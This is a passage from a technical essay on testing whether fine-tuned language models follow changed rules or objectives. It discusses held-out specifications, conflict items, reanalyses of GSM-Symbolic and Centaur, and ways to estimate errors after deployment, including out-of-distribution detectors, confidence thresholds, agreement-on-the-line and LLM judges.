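The irrelevant text raised the average on the other environments in all six cases, by between 6% and 33% in relative terms. (Liu and colleagues state larger percentages for model A than their success rates imply.) The gain on the trained task was slightly lower in two cases, by 4 points and 1 point, and slightly higher in the other four. Liu and colleagues warn that too much irrelevant text makes the task too hard to learn.

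Even with the added text, average performance on the other environments stayed below its level before RL in every case. The method therefore reduced forgetting but did not teach the models to handle new environments. This is to be expected when the randomised element is irrelevant, because the model practises finding the useful part of a long description but not following a rule that has changed.

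Broader training before RL reduced later losses on the tasks it covered, but seems to have increased them on tasks it left out. After RL on WebShop, model A's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. Model B's SFT had included ALFWorld, and its success rate there fell only from 21.9% to 17.0%. On Sokoban, which that SFT had left out, model A's success rate stayed at about 12.5%, while model B's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%.

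### Telling a rule from a range

Testing whether a model has learned a rule requires values outside the training range. In the persuasion game, one could train on values of β from 0.5 to 1.5 and then test β = 3. The prompt would state that the evidence is twice as likely if the defendant is guilty, so that the test doesn't depend on how the model judges the evidence. With equal starting odds, the correct answer is 8 / (8 + 1) = 0.89. A model that treats 3 as 1.5, the largest value in training, would answer 0.74, and one that ignores β and uses Bayes' rule would answer 0.67.

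A model that has learned the rule may still fail outside its training range because the new cases are harder, as large card values were in General Points. Training a second model directly on the new values would show how hard they are. If the second model also fails, the calculation is probably too hard. If it succeeds, the first model's training didn't teach it enough to handle values outside its range.

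It would also help to vary the width of the range and the number of different rules separately, as the regression experiments did. If a model learns only a range, raising the upper limit of β from 1.5 to 2 should move the point where errors begin by about the same amount, and adding more values below 1.5 should make little difference above 1.5. If it learns the rule, enough added variety within the same limits should also reduce errors outside them.

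Testing a model only on new coefficients can't show that it will follow any rule it reads. The test needs rules of a kind missing from training, and the experimenter has to check that they aren't old rules under new names, as Bayes' rule and divisible updating were. One possible rule is that a court disregards all evidence in the defendant's favour. No choice of α and β reproduces that rule in general, but a person could follow it after reading one sentence. The random action names in Sokoban were only a modest version of this test, because the legal moves stayed the same.

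## Testing a fine-tuned model on changed specifications before use

The usual test of a fine-tuned model is a set of new problems from the program that generated its training data. If J still counts as 10 in every test hand of General Points, a model can get a perfect score while ignoring the rule for J's value, however many hands the test contains.

### Holding out whole specifications

To find out how a model handles a new rule, the developer has to keep some rules out of training. A random split of the examples usually won't do this. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 hands spread evenly across 20 rules for the face cards, and the developer randomly sets aside a tenth of the hands for testing. Each rule then has about 450 hands in the training set and 50 in the test set, so the model has practised every rule in the test. If the developer trains on 16 of the rules and tests on the other four,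 every test hand uses a rule that is new to the model.

The usual test split, which holds out data from the tasks used in training, can hide how much models differ on new tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 models to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, and measured the models' average loss on the actual choices. On new participants in the same experiments, the eight models they compared most closely were almost tied, with losses between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the same eight models had losses between 0.788 and 1.033.

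All 14 fine-tuned models also beat the best model without fine-tuning on the familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. The model without fine-tuning has 14 billion weights, more than all but one of the fine-tuned models, so the comparison puts the smaller ones at a disadvantage. Even so, a developer who had tested the fine-tuned models only on new participants in the familiar experiments would have expected all 14 to beat it on the new experiments too.

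### Changing one element, then several

If a test changes the rule, the wording and the format together, a low score doesn't show which change caused the trouble. It is better to start with one change at a time. For a model that trained with J worth 10 and a target of 24, the hand J, 4, 2, 8 could appear in these versions:

| Test | Change to the prompt | A correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | (10 − 4) × (8 / 2) = 24 |
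| Wording | "A jack has the value ten" | (10 − 4) × (8 / 2) = 24 |
| Format | Give the formula only, with no list of cards | (10 − 4) × (8 / 2) = 24 |
| Rule | J counts as 5 | 8 × (5 − 4 / 2) = 24 |
| Objective | The target is 20 | 10 + 4 + 8 − 2 = 20 |
| Rule and objective | J counts as 5 and the target is 20 | 5 × (8 / 4 + 2) = 20 |

Combined tests matter because changes to the specification can interfere with each other. If a model keeps 90% of its successes under a new rule and 90% under a new target, we might expect it to keep about 81% when both change. If it keeps only 40%, the single-change tests were misleading about how it would perform in use. A specification with four elements has four single changes and six pairs to test, which is still manageable.

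The developer should run the same tests on the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuned model solves 90% of the original hands and 10% of those in which J counts as 5. If the base model solves 12% and 11%, fine-tuning taught the original game but nothing that carries over to the new rule. If the base model solves 40% and 38%, fine-tuning removed much of the model's ability to play by the new rule. The base model may need a few examples in its prompt to get the answer format right, or its scores will be too low for a fair comparison.

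Some of the changes should not affect the right answer. Oh and Gobet tried this by shuffling the earlier trials in two experiments. In the first, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the earlier trials carried no information. Shuffling them hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the second, people chose between smaller rewards sooner and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer, so the predictions did change when the trials were shuffled. The second experiment is needed because a model that ignored order completely would have passed the first.

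### Counting conflict items

Suppose a test of a changed rule has 200 hands. Of these, 80 contain no face cards, so their answers are the same under both rules. The other 120 are conflict items. Model A applies the old rule to every hand without error. Model B applies the new rule but is poor at arithmetic, and it solves 40% of each kind of hand.

| | Same answer (80) | Conflict items (120) | Overall score | Old-rule score |
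|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 right | 0 right | 40% | 100% |
| Model B | 32 right | 48 right | 40% | 16% |

The two models have the same overall score, although Model A needs training on varied rules and Model B needs more practice at arithmetic. The 16% assumes that none of Model B's wrong answers happens to fit the old rule. The overall score would be even more misleading with fewer conflict items. If only 20 of the 200 hands had a face card, Model A would score 90%.

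The developer can find the conflict items before running any model by solving each problem under both rules and comparing the answers. In a multiple-choice test with two options, every wrong answer to a conflict item is also the old-rule answer, so a model that guesses will seem to follow the old rule half the time. Adding a third option that is wrong under both rules lets the developer distinguish guessing from following the old rule.

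### Why an altered item went wrong

General Points is convenient for finding the cause of an error because the model has to list the value of each card before it gives a formula. These are some possible answers to J, 4, 2, 8 when J counts as 11:

| Values listed | Formula | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 2, 8 | (10 − 4) × (8 / 2) | The model keeps to the old rule |
| 11, 4, 2, 8 | (10 − 4) × (8 / 2) | It copies the new value but doesn't use it |
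| 11, 4, 2, 8 | 11 × 2 + 8 − 4 | It uses the new rule but fails the task, reaching 26 |
| None | 11 × 2 + 8 / 4 | It solves the hand but breaks the format |

A strict scoring program would mark all four as wrong. The developer can check for format errors by scoring the answers twice, once strictly and once with a program that accepts a correct formula anywhere in the response. If the second score is much higher, the model can probably do the task. This check would have made Hou and colleagues' below-chance scores on MMLU-Pro easier to interpret.

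Many tasks don't require the model to state how it interprets the rule, so the developer has to use extra prompts to check. In one prompt, the developer can ask what J is worth in this game. In another, the developer can replace the J with a card marked 11, so that the model does the same arithmetic without having to apply a rule about face cards. If the model answers the first correctly but fails the second, it has trouble with the arithmetic.

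### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Failing to separate these causes can lead to much larger mistakes than misdiagnosing one model. GSM8K is a widely used set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates and wrote 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 language models, found consistently lower accuracy on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. The names and numbers are task parameters, so the variants tested whether models could solve fresh draws of problems they might have seen before, under the same rule.

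Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all with open weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. An earlier, simpler method of fitting the same statistical model had given two more, which suggests that some cases are close to the significance threshold. The count of eight is also before any correction for testing 20 models.

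Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model because the 5,000 variants are not independent. Each original question has 50 variants, and a language model that struggles with a question will tend to get many of its variants wrong. The mixed model gives each of the 100 questions its own level of difficulty and estimates, separately for each language model, how much the odds of a right answer change when the question is a variant. To see how reliable this estimate is, they drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the mixed model. They did this 2,000 times and called an effect significant if its estimate nearly always had the same sign.

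Accuracy may have changed even if the difference isn't statistically significant. With only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points in one model is hard to detect. A decline that recurs in most of 25 models is less likely to be chance. However, the models all answered the same questions, so anything odd about those questions would affect every model.

The variants contain larger numbers than the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift in their reanalysis. To measure its effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each problem. A problem with the numbers 20 and 5 gets 1.3 + 0.7 = 2, and the same problem with 200 and 50 gets 2.3 + 1.7 = 4. When they included this total in the mixed model, the difference between originals and variants was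 no longer significant for four of the eight language models. Harder arithmetic may therefore explain the drop in those four.

They also gave the eight models other prompt formats, which pointed to different causes in different models:

- Phi-2 still did worse on the variants when the prompt was reworded, but not when it could write a Python function and leave the calculation to the computer. Its difficulty was probably arithmetic.
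- Gemma-2b did worse after a simple rewording, but not when the format made it list the given quantities first. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
- Meta-Llama-3-8B often returned an empty answer in the new formats that used ordinary language, which looks like a failure of format.

Długosz and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses, since they rest only on the models' answers. For two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. Counting how often a model answers a variant with the original question's correct number would help, because such answers are a direct sign of memorisation. None of this shows how newer or larger models would perform.

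### Whether one altered test predicts another

Testing every possible change is impossible, so it would be useful if success on one altered test predicted success on the rest. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models with 2.7 to 32 billion weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained on either SNLI or MNLI, using at most 128 examples, and tested on seven other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the two largest models after training on SNLI; guessing would score 50%.

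| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | ANLI | WNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 70.7 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 73.9 | 69.6 |

A developer would choose OPT after testing only on SciTail, but OLMo2 after testing only on PAWS. OPT scored 86% on MNLI but did no better than chance on PAWS.

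Scores on different tests could still rise together because the model is getting better at the task overall. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted the score on each altered test from the score on the training task at the same checkpoint, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For example, if a checkpoint's SNLI score predicts 60% on one altered test and 70% on another, and the model actually gets 65% and 66%, the remainders are +5 and −4 percentage points. They calculated the correlation between the remainders for each pair of tests across all checkpoints.

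The correlations followed no general pattern and didn't become stronger in larger models. The study covers a single kind of task with very little training data, so pairs of tests may agree better with other tasks or more training data. Until someone shows that they do, each kind of change needs its own test.

### Centaur and its critics

The dispute over a model called Centaur shows how much a test's result depends on which part of the specification it changes. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used SFT to train Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, the same data that Oh and Gobet later used. The model reads the instructions for an experiment and a transcript of what one participant has seen and done so far, then predicts that participant's next choice.

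Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on several kinds of experiment that were not in its training data. Centaur had trained on a game in which players choose between spaceships to look for treasure on other planets, and one test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another test, called Maggie's farm, added a third option to a game of choosing between two sources of reward. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. The specialised model is a psychological model built for that kind of task.

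| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Centaur clearly did best, but neither test is very demanding. The magic carpet test changes the story but not the game, so a model that ignored the story entirely would do well. The other test adds a third option, but *Centaur* mentions in a footnote that the training data included similar games with more than three options. The model had therefore already been trained on games with both fewer and more options.

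Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions themselves. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and tried three alterations: removing the instructions, removing everything except the participant's past choices, and replacing the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes this order as "Please choose option A", which isn't the wording in the study.)

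When given no instructions or told to output J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than the original Llama on two of them. When given only past choices, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions.

The people in the data were never ordered to output J. How well Centaur matched their choices is therefore a kind of old-rule score, and a model that obeyed the order would have scored poorly. But the transcript also showed a participant who didn't always press J. A reader who understood the order might see that the participant had disobeyed it in dozens of trials and predict more disobedience. Testing only the first trial, before there are any past choices, would avoid this problem. Centaur also predicted choices significantly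 worse under every alteration than with the original text, so the instructions and other context had some influence.

Centaur's developers don't seem to have published a reply, and they didn't answer questions from Live Science before its article appeared. A later paper led by Binz, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), reports that Centaur matches human behaviour on new tasks better than its base model does, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This supports the claim that some of the training carries over, but it doesn't test whether Centaur follows changed instructions.

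An earlier critique by Xie and Zhu, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argued that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in each person's previous choices. Oh and Gobet checked this on 27 experiments with eight smaller models. They measured how much of each model's improvement over guessing remained as they removed more of the prompt:

| Prompt | Share of the improvement that remains |
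|---|---|
| Complete | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Vague phrases in place of what people saw and what happened | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

A negative share means the model did worse than guessing. Past choices alone were therefore not enough to beat guessing on average, and the models did depend on what the participants saw. Some of the fall may have a simpler cause. Prompts with phrases such as "some points" in place of a number look unlike anything in training, and a model can become confidently wrong on such text.

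The small loss from removing the instructions fits two explanations. Models may ignore whatever never varied in training, including the instructions, which are the same in every transcript of a given experiment. Or they may read the instructions but usually be able to work out the task from the rest of the transcript. Removing an instruction can't separate these explanations. A better test would use two groups of people who see the same things under instructions that call for different choices, and keep one group out of training. Items on which the groups choose differently would be conflict items with known answers.

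The comparison with Llama may also overstate Centaur's advantage, because a base model can perform much better with a better prompt than with the standard one. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about the structure of the spaceship game without training them on it. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

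### One game in forty wordings

The wording of a changed rule can affect the result. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured how much in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games from experimental economics, keeping each game's payoffs the same. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. The first player might be "Player A" in one description and "Employee 47" in another.

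For each game, Dong and colleagues recorded a model's choices with many payoffs and fitted a simple formula that predicts the choice from the payoffs. If a model offers 30% of the money in most descriptions of a game but 50% in a new one, a formula fitted to the others will predict an offer of $30 out of $100 in the new description, when the model actually offers $50. They compared this formula's predictions with those of a formula fitted to the new description itself, and measured the difference as a total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

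Across four general-purpose models, the average distance was 0.35. It was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, about 0.2 for two games of strategy, and 0.46 to 0.53 for the four games that involve sharing, trust or cooperation. Asking for a chain of thought lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.326. It helped most in games with an explicit table of payoffs, but made the results less consistent in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, came close to the best of the other models in the three games it played.

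The distance is a worst case over all possible ways of scoring the predictions, so 0.35 probably sounds more alarming than it should. By another of the paper's measures, knowing which description a model had read explained only a further 3% of the variation in its choices with a chain of thought, and 8% without. The descriptions may also not be equivalent in the social games, since many people would treat a colleague differently from a stranger.

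None of these models had been fine-tuned on the games, and a model trained on a single description might be either more or less consistent. In either case, the developer should write each changed rule in several ways. If a model follows "J counts as 5" but not "jacks are worth five points", a test with only one of those sentences would mislead the developer.

### Choosing a checkpoint and certifying it

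A test result applies only to the weights tested. Fine-tuning runs that score alike on ordinary items can differ widely on altered ones, as McCoy and colleagues found with BERT. Larger models can vary too. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the largest OLMo2 model on MNLI three times, its accuracy on SNLI averaged 81.8%, with a spread of 24.8 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, two runs at about 96% and a third at about 53%, which is close to guessing, would produce it.

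The altered scores of the OPT models also rose and fell unpredictably within a training run, while those of OLMo2 were steadier. The developer therefore has to test the exact checkpoint that will be used. To claim that a training method works in general, the developer needs several runs with different random seeds.

Success on a changed rule can peak early in SFT and then fall, so a test with changed rules is also useful for deciding when to stop training. But the best checkpoint's score on that test is likely to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% on conflict items. On a test with 120 such items, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the best of 20 independent scores would average about 58% or 59%. The overstatement is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes.

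Testing the chosen checkpoint on new hands with the same altered rule removes that error, but it doesn't show how the checkpoint handles other changes. A checkpoint chosen because it did well when J counted as 5 may have no advantage when J counts as 7 or when the target changes. The final test therefore needs specifications that the developer didn't use to train or choose the checkpoint.

The test also needs a fair number of changed specifications. Thousands of hands under one new rule still count as one, because the number of specifications matters here, just as the number of original questions did in GSM-Symbolic. A model that fails on 45% of new specifications has a 5% chance of passing five in a row. Passing 30 in a row would be good evidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, provided that the 30 are a random sample of the changes that will occur in use, which developers can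 rarely be sure of.

If the model fails the test and the developer retrains it to fix the problem, the developer has used the specifications in that test to select the model, so the next final test needs new ones. A program can generate new card values, but a person has to invent each new kind of rule.

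## Noticing failure in use when the correct answers are unknown

Even a careful test before use covers only the changes the developer thought of. Once the model is in use, people send it problems that nobody has solved yet, so the developer can't simply count its mistakes. The developer can still look for signs that the inputs have changed or that the answers have become wrong.

### Changed inputs and wrong answers

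The wording of prompts and the correct answers to them can change independently. If prompts start to say "a jack has the value ten" instead of "J counts as 10", the old answers are still right. But suppose a shop fine-tunes a model to add sales tax to its prices, and the prompts list the goods without stating the tax rate. When the government raises the rate, the prompts look the same as before, but all the answers are wrong. A program that checks only the prompts and the model's answers could not detect this.

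The size of a prompt change is also a poor guide to the damage it does, since changing "J counts as 10" to "J counts as 11" is harmful but alters the prompt less than the harmless rewording does.

### Detecting unusual inputs

One way to detect unusual text is to compare the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the base model give it:

log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x).

Fine-tuning raises the probability of text like the training data. Subtracting a prompt's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the fine-tuned model therefore gives a high value for familiar text and a low value for unfamiliar text. For example, a typical prompt might have a log-probability of −90 under the base model and −40 after fine-tuning, a difference of 50. A prompt on another subject might go from −90 to −95, a difference of −5.

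Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested this on open models with 7 and 13 billion weights. (This Zhang is not the one who led the experiments on risk aversion.) They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar text as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

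In one test, the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones were short sentences from film reviews. Probability alone scored 0.008, ranking the texts almost exactly backwards, because long texts have lower probabilities than short ones whatever their subject. Subtracting the base model's log-probability largely removes the effect of length, and the score rose to 1.000 for Llama-7B. The detector did less well when the unfamiliar texts resembled the familiar ones. On CLINC150, which contains user requests in 150 categories and others that fit none of them, it scored 0.917. A threshold that caught 95% of the requests outside the categories would also have wrongly flagged 38% of those inside them.

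Another kind of detector uses the model's internal activity. It represents each prompt as a vector h and measures how far h lies from the average training prompt, μ. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ describes how the training vectors vary in each direction. A difference counts for more in a direction where the training prompts hardly varied. On CLINC150, a detector of this type that also used the category labels scored 0.982.

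Unfamiliar questions to a fine-tuned model are harder to detect, because questions are often short. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore let the model answer first, then applied the ratio to both the question and the answer. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, gave a calculation and the answer 30. The table gives AUROC scores for MetaMath and a model fine-tuned on law, with general questions from two public datasets as the unfamiliar ones.

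| Model and unfamiliar questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Law, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Law, BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The version that worked best for the mathematics model did worse than guessing for the law model. The ratio for the answer alone was the only one that always beat guessing, but it did so only modestly on MetaMath. A developer would have to test any such detector on the model in question before relying on it.

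More recent research applies similar detectors to the second problem, wrong answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts them to language models and reports that they identify hallucinations in reasoning tasks from a single answer, with no extra training. It is unclear whether the detectors would work on a model that keeps following an old rule, because its internal activity may look normal when it carries out a procedure it repeated thousands of times in training.

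### A rule that changes by one word

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues changed the topic or the type of request, so their results don't show whether the ratio would detect a new value for J in an otherwise identical prompt. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes these broad changes from fine-grained ones, such as the difference between two medical conditions that look alike. Changing one word of the rule is closer to a fine-grained change.

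In principle, the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the base model's could reveal that a prompt counts J as 11 instead of 10. Suppose the fine-tuned model was trained on the prompts as well as the answers, and J always counted as 10. It might then give "11" a probability of 0.00001 where the base model gives it 0.1. That token adds log(0.00001 / 0.1), or about −9.2, to the log ratio. Averaged over a 200-token prompt, that is only about −0.05 per token, which random variation in the cards could easily hide, so the detector should use the most surprising single token instead of the average. But SFT often trains only on the answers, which gives the fine-tuned model no particular reason to assign "11" a low probability.

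The Mahalanobis distance might also be sensitive to such a change. A fixed sentence produces little variation between training prompts, so if the standard deviation in some direction is 0.01, a shift of 0.1 is ten standard deviations. Unfortunately, writing "ten" for "10" could have the same effect.

If the prompts come from a template, a much simpler method is to have an ordinary program remove the task parameters and compare the remaining text with the training template, word by word. This will always find the changed number. Someone still has to read the difference and decide whether it matters, and the method doesn't help if people write their own prompts.

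### Estimating errors from confidence

Several methods try to estimate the error rate from unlabelled problems (those without known answers). Importance weighting takes labelled validation problems and gives more weight to the kinds that are more common in use. Suppose a model gets 12% of hands with face cards wrong and 6% of the others. If two thirds of the validation hands have face cards, its validation error rate is 10%. If that share rises to 90% in use, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 6% = 11.4%.

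*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. If the weights depend only on the cards, a new value for J breaks this assumption and the estimate stays at 11.4%. If the weights also depend on the rule, there are no validation hands with the new rule to weight more heavily.

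Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses the model's own confidence. The developer gives each validation problem a confidence score, such as the probability of the model's preferred answer, and chooses a threshold t so that

share of validation scores below t = validation error rate.

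The estimate for new problems is then

estimated error rate = share of new scores below t.

This assumes that the share of answers above a given confidence level still roughly matches the share that are correct. In tests that mostly involved image classifiers, the assumption often held. For ordinary variations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. But the errors were much larger when familiar categories contained new subgroups, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. On four sets of such tests, the average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points.

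A changed rule can make the method severely underestimate the error rate. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 validation hands wrong, so the developer sets the threshold so that 100 of the confidence scores fall below it. The value of J then changes from 10 to 11, and 600 of the next 1,000 hands are conflict items. If the model applies the old rule with unchanged confidence, about 100 scores still fall below the threshold and the estimate stays at 10%. But the model gets all 600 conflict items wrong, along with about 40 of the other 400 hands, so the true error rate is about 64%.

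Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple case that looks similar. A classifier relies partly on a feature that determines the answer and partly on one that is only correlated with it, and the correlation weakens in use. When the two features favour different answers, their effects partly cancel and the classifier's confidence falls, so the threshold still gives the right number of errors. But if a model has stopped using the rule sentence, that sentence doesn't offset the old answer, and there is no reason to expect the model's confidence to fall.

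They also prove a more general limit. Without assumptions about the model or the change, nobody can work out the error rate from labelled old data and unlabelled new data unless those data also determine the correct answers. Solved hands in which J counts as 10 don't determine the answers when J counts as 11, so a person or program has to read the new rule and apply it.

Confidence doesn't always stay the same when the task changes. Qwen2.5-7B's answers to General Points under new rules were mostly wrong under the old rule too, and a model producing such answers might well be less confident. An unfamiliar layout could also lower a model's confidence while its answers remain correct, which would make the estimated error rate too high.

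### Confidence in long answers

Garg and colleagues' classifiers chose from a fixed list of answers, while a language model that reasons step by step produces hundreds of tokens, each with its own probabilities. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) summarises these probabilities using entropy, −Σ p log p, over the 20 likeliest tokens at each step. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.33, and two at 0.5 each give about 0.69. A small classifier then uses features such as the highest entropy in the answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. Averaging these estimates over many answers gives an estimate of the model's accuracy.

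The tests covered ten mathematics and science benchmarks and nine models with 3 to 20 billion weights. When the classifier was trained on one easy and one very hard benchmark, the average error in estimating accuracy on the other eight ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. With two benchmarks of medium difficulty, it ranged from 9 to 19 points, so the choice of labelled data matters. The amount matters too, since training on a single benchmark led to typical errors of 20 to 27 points.

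Using only the highest entropy in each answer, average thresholded confidence had a median error of 8 points across all combinations of models and training benchmarks, compared with 13 for the classifier. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also found that good estimates for a whole benchmark didn't depend on picking out individual wrong answers. Such a method can therefore show that a model does poorly on a group of problems, even when it can't reliably identify which answers to reject.

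These benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty, and models are usually less certain on harder problems. None of the benchmarks contradicts a rule the model practised in fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about conflict items.

A related approach adjusts a model's confidence using agreement instead of correct answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.08 when the language of the problems changed, compared with 0.14 for the models' token probabilities. The paper also notes that the method's formal guarantee no longer holds after any such change.

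### Agreement between copies

Other methods compare several models. If they often give different answers to the same problem, some of them must be wrong (assuming there is only one right answer). Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to turn the amount of disagreement into an estimate of accuracy. In many tests with image classifiers, a model's accuracy on new data followed a straight line when plotted against its accuracy on validation data:

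Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(validation accuracy) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out proportions near 0 and 1. The agreement between pairs of models followed almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(validation agreement) + b.

Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers. The developer runs several models on both sets of problems, counts how often each pair agrees, and fits a and b. The developer then uses a and b to convert each model's validation accuracy into an estimate for the new problems. For example, if a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on validation data should have about 77% on the new data. A refined version also uses how often each model agrees with the others, and needs at least three models.

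The refined version was usually accurate to within about two percentage points. It was off by about five points on two datasets where accuracy didn't follow a line. Agreement didn't follow a line there either, a warning the developer could see without knowing any correct answers.

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained for a long time on one task. Fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model are much more alike, so *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests several ways of making them differ. The table shows the error of the estimates for small GPT-2 and OPT models, as a percentage of the true score. The first two columns are for models trained on Wikipedia and tested on questions about text from Amazon and Reddit, and the last is for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI.

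| What differs between the copies | Amazon | Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights of a new final layer | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training examples | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Random tenth of the training examples | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Copies that differed only in the order or choice of examples agreed too often on the new data, which made them look more accurate than they were. Giving the copies different random final layers worked best, but a model that writes out its answers usually keeps its existing output layer. For such models, it is more practical to compare copies of different pretrained models, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, which also produced matching lines.

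### Copies that share the same error

Agreement can reveal an error only if the copies differ on it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes five copies to sort numbers, always "in ascending order", and users then ask for descending order. If all five ignore the change, they sort 7, 2, 9, 4 as 2, 4, 7, 9 and agree as often as they did on the validation problems. The fitted line has a = 1 and b = 0, so each model's estimated accuracy equals its validation accuracy, although nearly all the answers are wrong. The points also lie exactly on a line, so the warning sign Baek and colleagues recommend doesn't appear.

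Comparing answers from more copies of the same model wouldn't help, because they all trained on the same fixed element, but comparing different pretrained models might. After the same training on General Points, Llama mostly kept to the old card values and Qwen didn't, so comparing their answers could have exposed the problem. In Sokoban, however, both models kept using the old names for the moves, so they would probably have given many of the same wrong answers.

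*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also notes that agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong. Its method combines the specialised model's predictions with those of a broadly trained model, and generally gave better estimates than earlier methods. Because the broadly trained model never went through the narrow training, it should be useful after a change of rule if it can follow the new instruction and solve the problem. If it can do neither, its disagreement with the specialised model is little evidence that the specialised model is wrong.

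### Programs that check answers

In General Points and similar tasks, a checking program can measure the error rate directly, even on problems that nobody has solved. The program must use the new rule. If it still counts J as 10, it will accept wrong answers that follow the old rule.

That outdated program can also calculate the old-rule score without anyone solving the new problems. Suppose J, Q and K all have new values. If a model follows the new rule, its answers should pass the old program mainly on hands without face cards, about a third of random hands. If 90% of its answers pass, it has almost certainly kept the old rule. A low score is less informative, because the model's answers could be wrong under both rules.

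For tasks that a program can't check, developers often use another language model as a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that some methods of correcting for the judge's mistakes stop working when the share of right answers changes. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model being judged is right 90% of the time, about 98% of the approved answers and 53% of the rejected ones are right. If the model's accuracy then falls to 40%, the judge approves 48% of its answers. Applying the old percentages to these verdicts gives an estimated accuracy of 74%.

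It is better to use the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers:

(0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40.

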